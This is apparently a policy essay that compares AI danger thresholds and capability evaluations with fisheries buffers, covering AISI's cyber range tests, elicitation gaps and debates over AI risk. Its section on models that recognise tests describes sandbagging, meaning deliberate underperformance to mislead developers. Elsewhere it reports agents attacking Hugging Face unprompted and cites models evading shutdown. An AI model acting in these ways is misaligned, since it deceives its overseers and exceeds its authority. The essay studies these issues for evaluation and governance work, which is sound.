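Developers also revise these documents much more often than ICES revises its reference points. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, shortly after Astra approached the Critical level for hacking. Revising a limit when it is close to being crossed isn't necessarily suspicious, since ICES changed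 its mackerel reference points while the stock was below the line, but ICES doesn't fish, whereas developers are revising limits on their own products.

### Anthropic's biology decision of May 2025

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 shows how a company applies such a threshold when the evidence is unclear. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the company's 2024 policy, which required a standard set of protections for its existing models and a stricter set, ASL-3, for models that could help people develop biological and similar weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

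On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections. It announced that it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had been able to rule this out for all its earlier models. It had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold.

Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial described in the technical document Anthropic released with the model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of both margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. A working weapon also takes much more than a good plan, so Anthropic's staff had to judge what the scores implied about the threshold.

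Anthropic's decision placed the burden of proof on anyone claiming the model was safe, much as ICES's buffer does. But Anthropic did not specify a numerical standard like ICES's 95%, so another company could have concluded from the same scores that it had ruled out the danger.

Caution was also a fairly small burden in this case. The ASL-3 protections include tighter security against theft of the model and programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, but Anthropic could still sell Opus 4. A fishing company that loses most of its catch because of an uncertain estimate has far more reason to fight it.

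### The UK's cyber test of December 2026

OpenAI reasoned in the same way about hacking. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, OpenAI had enough further evidence to declare in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level. In November, it gave the same rating to Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

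A model qualifies as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. AISI's outside test, published on 1 December, is mainly relevant to the ability to devise new attacks.

For the test, AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Its defences included a separate computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on individual machines (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and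 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

Each model started on a computer with network access and hacking tools but no password for the company's systems. It had to take control of the research division's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. The testers told it only the goal.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Chance can't explain a difference that large. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

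The test conditions are a bigger source of doubt than the number of runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. On the other hand, the network was small and didn't have the careless users and forgotten old systems that help attackers in real companies. A human guide, a larger budget or better supporting software might also have improved the models' results.

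AISI had also misconfigured the network's router. The mistake let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services directly, whereas AISI had intended that it would first have to break into the outward-facing machines. Real networks have similar mistakes, and the models had to find this one themselves, so their success was real, but the network they defeated was weaker than the one AISI had designed.

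AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This is reasonable because the models, given only a goal, tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. How strongly the results support the rating depends on what counts as a hardened target, since nobody was defending the network and the router mistake removed one of its barriers. Success on one simulated network also can't show that a model can find unknown flaws in many real systems, although OpenAI's definition doesn't require a model to be capable of both.

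### Units, and comparisons between laboratories

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. These are two of the three OpenAI models that AISI tested. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges use real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench uses complete attack scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
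| AISI's Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Depending on the row, Astra went from failing to a perfect score, roughly doubled its success rate, or made no visible progress. All of these results can be right, because the percentage depends on how hard the tasks are, and each tester chooses its own tasks. Even the order of difficulty is uncertain, since both models did better on the challenges labelled hard than on those labelled medium. Fishery surveys would have the same problem if research vessels used nets of different sizes and each reported its catch as a percentage of what its net could hold.

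A tester can avoid much of this by giving different companies' models the same test. AISI did so with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found them about equally capable at hacking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The Zero Energy results of December 2026, by contrast, covered only OpenAI's models, though AISI said it expected to test other companies' models later.

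AISI has also tried measuring capability in units of time, using what is called a time horizon. Testers work out how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months. The slower rate implies a 2.8-fold increase in a year, and the faster one a 5.9-fold increase. Newer models then did better than AISI had projected.

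Hours have no upper limit, which is an advantage over percentages. But somebody has to find out how long the tasks take people, and AISI could only estimate this for a range like The Last Ones. The result also depends on how many tokens the model can use. AISI's estimates assumed a limit of 2.5 million, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, 29 times as many. An hour of hacking also can't be added to an hour of virology, so a regulator would need a separate scale for each danger.

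OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a more general unit. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposed shared safety standards for developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company would use perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model had reached a threshold. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so a loss of 1.880 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.6. Companies could compare their figures if they used the same text and allowed for differences in how they divide it into tokens. But nobody knows how to convert loss or perplexity into a measure of danger. The proposal also did not specify the threshold.

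Neither the tonnage of a fish stock nor a model's hacking horizon (the length of the hacking tasks it can complete) measures harm directly. Tonnage is still useful because assessors have decades of records of how many young fish a stock of a given size produced, including, for some stocks, years when it collapsed. There are no comparable records linking hacking horizons to harm, so a regulator who measured one precisely still wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

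### How quickly tests wear out

The Last Ones was unsolved until April 2026. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it on their first attempt. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Testers call a test saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. A saturated test can show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far the model exceeds it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example from ExploitBench, which tests how well models attack flawed software. Astra scored 100% on the original version but 39% on one rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, a regulator who had only the original score would not have known that the model still had room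 to improve.

Time and cost can still distinguish models that always succeed. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. These figures have units, and they help show who could afford an attack. They also depend on the company's chip speeds and prices, so they can fall even if the model hasn't become better at hacking.

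Running an existing test is quick. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, but the results came out about two weeks after the release. The number of models is also manageable. AISI studied more than 30 leading systems in roughly its first two years, and by the estimates in the previous section there might be about 11 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. Building new tests in time is harder. Zero Energy took five months to build, while GPT-6.2 Astra appeared less than three months after OpenAI rated its predecessor.

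Developers have responded by separating routine checks from deeper studies. OpenAI's framework relies on quick evaluations that the company can repeat for frequent releases, and on occasional, more thorough ones to confirm that the quick ones still work. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. This resembles a yearly fish survey more than an inspection of every boat, but a fish stock usually changes less in a year than leading AI models do in a few months.

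A fish survey can also keep the same method for many years, whereas an AI test stops being informative once the best models master it. Testers can connect an old test to its replacement by giving both to the same models, if some of those models score above 0% and below 100% on each. Zero Energy's pass-or-fail results give none of the three models tested a score in that range, so testers would need partial scores, such as the number of steps completed in The Last Ones.

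## How far evaluations can miss what a model can do

GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range proved that the model could take over that network. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed because it lacked the ability, or because AISI gave it the wrong tools, too little time or unhelpful instructions. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, just as the largest fish caught in a lake is a lower bound on the size of the largest fish in it.

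This makes the fourth condition, a known error and a buffer to cover it, harder to meet in AI than in fisheries. Assessors can overestimate or underestimate a stock, but testers who fail to draw out a model's abilities always err towards underestimating the danger, and ICES's buffer doesn't cover a one-sided error.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it tools such as a command line, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or run several copies that criticise one another's work. They can also put the model in a scaffold, or harness, a program that calls the model repeatedly and feeds back the results of its actions. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft because a technique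 that helps one model on one task often doesn't carry over to another.

On a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Researchers on another project then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. Someone who had seen only the first result would have thought the model nearly harmless in this respect.

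Successes need interpretation too. A model may have seen the answers in training, or the test may be easier than its designers intended, as AISI's was. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of similar ones, but it won't necessarily succeed in 60% of real attacks.

### The premises behind a reassuring result

Peter Barnett, whose study of compute caps appeared earlier, and Lisa Thiergart have set out what a regulator must believe before treating a failed test as evidence of safety. For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) gives three premises:

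1. **The testers have thought of every route to severe harm.** They can't test for an attack that hasn't occurred to them.
2. **The test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones.** A model that fails the stand-in must also be unable to do the harmful task. If there is another way to do the harm that doesn't need the tested skill, failure is no reassurance.
3. **The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.** Otherwise they may mistake their own shortcomings for the model's.

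Barnett and Thiergart think testers might justify all three premises when the worry is misuse by people. The testers would only have to be better than the attackers, and they can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify the premises when the worry is a model acting on its own, because it might find routes to harm that no human had considered or use abilities that no human knew how to draw out.

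Developers also use tests of today's model to decide whether it is safe to build the next one. They look for a precursor, a weaker ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This use requires the three premises to hold for future threats and for the precursors, and it adds four more. The dangerous ability must be impossible without the precursor, and the gap between the two must be wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Testers must also track everything that improves models, including data, methods and compute, and their forecasts must be accurate.

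A model will presumably learn basic programming before it can write code with a well-hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can show rigorously that dangerous abilities in general have such precursors, and that two abilities might appear together because both depend on a third improvement. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear without warning, which gives this argument some support. Forecasters also lack a track record, and there may not be many more generations of models in which to build one.

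Barnett and Thiergart therefore want developers to publish and justify these premises, and outside experts to check the justifications. They want development to halt if a developer can't justify the premises.

### When failure is informative

In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that a model failing a test is not, on its own, strong evidence that it lacks the ability. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a failure is better evidence the harder the testers tried. If several skilled teams with more time and better access than any likely attacker all fail to draw out an ability, attackers will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, so the practical disagreement is over whether testers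 ever have that much of an advantage.

Their advantage depends on the developer's security. Once attackers have downloaded or stolen a model, they can train it further too, and they can keep trying for years. Outsiders also can't tell how good a foreign intelligence service is at this work, because that information is classified. A model's failure on a test could therefore be good evidence about what amateurs can do with it through a monitored service, but almost no evidence about what a state could do with its own copy.

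To judge whether testers tried hard enough, AISI raises the number of tokens a model may use until the score stops improving, and it is working to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, so a failure there is unlikely to result from too small a budget. In hacking tests, however, testers may stop while the score is still rising, and then they can't tell how high it would have gone. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

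Even after a model's score stops rising with more of the same treatment, a different scaffold might still raise it.

### The gap measured in training compute

A ten-point rise on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point rise on a hacking test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to put such gains on one scale by asking by what factor training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. They called this factor the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with a new technique performs as well as a model trained with five times the compute but without the technique, the gain is 5.

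One example is a method for solving mathematical word problems. A model writes 100 solutions, and a second copy, trained to recognise correct reasoning, picks the best. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that used this method beat a 175-billion-parameter version without it, although the larger one had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the second copy took only about 0.05% as much compute as the original training run, but answering a question took 200 times as much as before.

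Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. AISI, like Heim and Koessler, reports the gains as 5 to 20, which makes them sound more bounded than they were. Several of the figures are minimums, because the comparisons showed only that a small improved model beat a particular larger one.

The scale can also exaggerate gains, because a modest improvement looks like an enormous multiple of compute on tasks where extra training barely helps. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions had an estimated gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute when human judges compared its answers, but no gain on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warned that inventors tend to publish the benchmarks on which their methods do best. The models they studied are also old now, and developers have since built many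 of these techniques into ordinary training.

### Newer measurements

More recent studies keep the model fixed and change how testers run it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks, which require skills such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes attempts disrupted by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the scaffold's design may not account for the whole difference. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 to 6 points.

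Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but at the harder level, the strongest of Anthropic's models gained the most from it. AISI found a similar pattern with token budgets. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking tasks that a leading model could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the lower limit had also understated how fast models were improving. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

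There is some evidence that scaffolds are becoming less important. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them, such as recovering from a failed step or deciding when to stop. If so, testers will need elaborate scaffolds less, but they will still have to let the model act. Early releases of the V4 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did about as well in plain chat as in a basic coding environment. The final releases, which had more of this training, did clearly better in the coding environment than in chat, so a tester who relied on chat would have underestimated them more than the early ones.

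The effect of a better scaffold is also hard to separate from that of a larger computation budget. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, a 2026 study of scaffolding, an agent that paused to report its difficulties scored higher on a set of puzzle games but also used more computation in every comparison. The researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the extra computation. Either would help an attacker, but a regulator who wants to predict the next gain needs to know how much each contributed.

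Starace also cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which scores varied too much to predict, but the models' ranking stayed stable. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident about which of two models was better at hacking without knowing whether either had crossed a danger threshold.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle games in that study, called ARC-AGI-3, don't test a dangerous ability, but they show the elicitation gap clearly. A model must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with a person.

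In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did at the ARC-AGI-3 games, since the same model had beaten several commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead.

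ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, later ran GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November 2026, but only with the adapted setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
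| GPT-6 Astra, best result | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs confirmed the effect. A larger budget doesn't explain it, because GPT-6 Astra's best result with the adapted setup cost about $19,000, while its best with the standard setup cost $26,000. At low effort, ARC Prize spent $38,000 on the standard setup and got 17.5%, so spending more on that setup would have been a poor way to find out what the model could do.

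ARC Prize now reports both scores because they serve different purposes. The standard setup tests every company's model the same way, so it allows fairer comparisons. The adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability needs the higher score, since an attacker will use whatever works best.

OpenAI looked for a fault because it expected its model to do better. If the test had covered a dangerous skill that no earlier model had shown, nobody would have had that reason to doubt the low score, and it would have been a relief.

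### Models that recognise a test

So far, testers have caused evaluations to understate what a model can do. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that hides its hacking ability, so that its developer chooses security measures that are too weak.

Researchers have observed parts of this separately. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models. This shows that the model's activity differed between the two, but not that the difference affected its behavior. The researchers also measured a model's score on multiple-choice questions, then told it to do badly and measured it again. Because the model was told to underperform,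 the experiment can't show how often models do so without being told. The researchers also knew what the model scored when it wasn't underperforming, which testers of a new model don't know.

Even a small rate of deliberate underperformance would make failed tests much less reassuring. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that testers would elicit the ability from a capable model 95% of the time. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 5%. But if one capable model in ten would hold back without anyone noticing, the chance after a failed test is about 13%. Even perfect elicitation from the other nine would lower that only to about 9%, and repeating the test wouldn't help if the model held back every time.

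Testers can train a model further on a task, which tends to bring out an ability it has been hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for known kinds of software flaw, where people can supply good examples. It would fail for skills beyond any human's, because nobody could write the examples.

A model that deliberately underperforms on a capability test is like a fishing crew that underreports its catch. Fish are a weaker parallel because, even when they dodge a net, they aren't trying to influence the assessment. Stock assessors can also use scientific surveys instead of relying only on crews' reports. Capability tests have no such independent check, since every measurement depends on the model's own behavior.

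### A buffer for a capability test

For northeast Atlantic mackerel, σ is 0.179, so ICES's formula puts the buffered line 34% above the danger line. With AI, the danger comes from too much capability, so a regulator would divide the danger line by 1.34 and act before the measurement reached it. This requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful, such as the length of hacking task that a model can complete, rather than percentages. If the danger line were 40 hours, an invented figure, and σ were the same as for mackerel, the regulator would act when a model tested at about 30 hours.

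σ is hard to estimate. Repeating the same test gives only the statistical error, which would be tiny for a model that fails every time. Comparing different testers is better, and *ReCreate* (2026) allows a rough calculation. One model attempted the same software problems under five scaffolds, solving 147 with the best and between 102 and 119 with each of the others. That spread implies a σ between 0.13 and 0.16, slightly less than for mackerel.

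But the figure measures how much the scaffolds disagreed, not how far they all fell short. The model solved 184 of the problems under at least one scaffold and only 52 under all five. A regulator who had only the weakest score, 102, and allowed for a σ of 0.16 would have put the model's limit at about 133. (Some of the 184 may reflect luck, since five attempts with the same scaffold would also solve more problems than one.)

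Evaluations with small token budgets greatly underestimate what models can do, but the shortfall may be partly predictable. With AISI's higher token limit, one recent model could complete hacking tasks about six times as long, 4 hours instead of 40 minutes, and a leading model could complete tasks about seven times as long. A regulator could multiply results from the lower limit by six or seven and keep the buffer for the remaining uncertainty. But this correction would soon be out of date, because newer models gain more from a larger budget.

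The gains Davidson and colleagues report suggest how wide a margin might need to be. Suppose a regulator sets the danger line at the ability of an unaided model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and wants to allow for later improvements worth a fivefold or twentyfold increase in compute. The last column assumes that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example.

| Margin | σ that would produce it | Compute at which to act (FLOP) | Time for developers to cross the margin |
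| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.34-fold, as for mackerel | 0.179 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 6 weeks |
| 5-fold | 0.98 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 months |
| 20-fold | 1.82 | 5 × 10^24 | 14 months |

A developer would therefore have to take precautions 8 to 14 months before its unaided models reached the danger line. That might be tolerable if the precautions imposed little burden. But if the regulator stopped every model within that margin, it would stop many harmless ones, and developers would have good reason to dispute the margin. The true margin is also uncertain, because several improvements can be combined. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining them but didn't have the data to estimate a ceiling on the total gain.

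A narrower margin is defensible if testers have already used the best available scaffold, tools and budget, because it then has to cover only what they missed and what others will invent later. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer who monitors how customers use a model, and can cut them off, may need an even narrower margin. The developer can no longer do either once people can download the model.

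Anthropic included a safety margin in its scoring in 2023. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. This margin might still have missed GPT-4 Turbo's skill with memory flaws. The model's average success rate was 5%, so it could have passed half the tasks only if it succeeded exactly 10% of the time on those and never on the rest. With a better scaffold, it succeeded 71% of the time.

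### Retesting old models

Fisheries scientists can learn how wrong their old estimates were by comparing them with newer ones, as Edgar and colleagues did. AI researchers could do the same, and they would have a great advantage because a developer that has kept a model from 2023 can test it with the methods of 2026, whereas nobody can go back and survey the sea as it was in 2010.

A retrospective study would start with a list of past tests that influenced decisions, especially those where a developer or government body concluded that a model lacked a dangerous ability. Researchers would draw tests from the list at random, because published examples such as GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% attract attention for being extreme. They would first repeat each test exactly, to check that they could reproduce the old score. Then they would run the same model with the best current scaffold, tools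 and budget, and with further training on similar tasks.

For tests measured in hours, they would divide each new result by the old one and take the logarithm of the ratio. The average of these logarithms would show how far the old tests fell short, and their standard deviation could be used as σ. Sorting the results by the time between the two tests would show how quickly a margin becomes too small.

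The study should also count how many reassuring conclusions the new results overturned. Researchers would need 59 retests with no reversals to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of these conclusions was wrong. AISI studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, so retesting each in two areas would be roughly enough, though two results for the same model aren't fully independent.

Cadrin's objection to such comparisons in fisheries is weaker here, because a genuine new success shows that the old result was too low. But the new result would still be only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the study would give only a minimum for the error. It would also not detect a model that deliberately underperformed both times.

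Researchers would need better records than most published studies provide. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that tested language models. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. A study of dangerous capabilities would therefore have to rely on records from developers and government testers, and on developers keeping old models usable.

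## Disagreement over where the danger lies

A buffer is a distance from a danger line, so it is useless until someone draws the line. Fisheries scientists can disagree about whether the line belongs at 200,000 or 250,000 tonnes, but they agree that the danger below it is too few young fish. People who worry about AI fear different things, and each fear suggests limiting a different quantity.

### Four accounts of the danger

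Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the danger begins at a certain level of general capability. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its goals, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. A system far more capable than people would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, and people would probably not survive. It would hardly matter who owned the system or why they built it. Nobody knows how much capability is too much, so the institute wants to limit training compute and the research that makes compute go further.

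The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reaches the same conclusion in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), which compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that a driver who can't tell where the edge is should stop, and that slowing to 50 isn't enough. ICES sometimes reasons this way too, as when it advised no catch of Faroese ling because the forecast of a recovery depended on a guess. But ICES knew roughly where the danger line for ling was, while Häggström's driver has no estimate of the distance to the edge and so can't calculate a buffer.

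Most company frameworks place the danger in specific kinds of misuse, such as biological weapons and hacking. Anthropic, for example, judged in its *System Card* (2026) for its September models that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On this view, a company limits access to the dangerous ability and can sell the rest of the model to anyone.

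Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has come to worry more about AI that builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He was also concerned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. On this view, the quantity to limit would be the speed of improvement, and especially the use of each new model in research on the next.

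*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) also rejects the idea that danger begins at a fixed but unknown level of capability, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. If so, the same level of capability could be acceptable at one company and reckless at another.

The AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the effects of AI depend mainly on how people and institutions use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect models to keep improving quickly but think the effects will be felt only as fast as people and organizations change. Even if AI designs drugs much faster, for example, the drugs still have to go through clinical trials. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published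 by the Knight First Amendment Institute. All three expect highly capable models to be widely available whatever governments do, so they want society to become better at withstanding misuse. This view gives little reason to cap training, but it would support limits on particular uses where defences are poor.

| Where the danger lies | What to limit | What would show that the line is near |
| --- | --- | --- |
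| General capability | Training compute and research on methods | Nothing reliable, in the institute's view |
| Specific misuse | Access to particular abilities | Hacking tests and uplift trials |
| AI automating AI research | The speed of improvement | The pace of progress compared with earlier years |
| Deployment and institutions | Particular uses | Records of adoption and harm |

People can hold more than one of these views. Amodei's company, for example, has thresholds for both biological weapons and automated research. But a single legal limit has to use one quantity, and the first column doesn't show how much weight each fear deserves.

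### Reading the speed of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the speed of progress. It should be the easiest threshold to agree on because it is a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the baseline as the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and that AI assistance explained perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

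Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR took a position between the two. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

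These readings differ less about the facts than about what to do when an estimate falls right at the threshold. ICES's buffer would have prompted action well before that point, but Anthropic's threshold has no buffer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement either.

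A doubling also implies more automation than it might seem to. Cotra reasons that capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so if compute grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

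speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

With the same compute, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to raise the left side to 2 or 3. Cotra's best guess is about 10 times, because new ideas get harder to find. The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If researchers' work counted for two thirds and compute for one third, researchers would need to work only 2.8 to 5.2 times as fast.

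Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such measurements capture research at all. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and METR's evidence came largely from tasks with checkable answers. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Their results and METR's are compatible, since models could greatly speed up human researchers without being able to replace them. Both tests can be repeated every few months, which could soon show whether the third or fourth position is closer to the truth, at least on this question.

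### How much evidence could settle

The best study of whether evidence can close such gaps, published in journal form as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), gives less reason for hope. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting world events, and half were worried specialists. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing.

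The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. After weeks of argument, the gap was still about 20 percentage points, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments.

The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most of the candidate questions would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to a top question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points. Little of the disagreement therefore came from facts that anyone could soon check.

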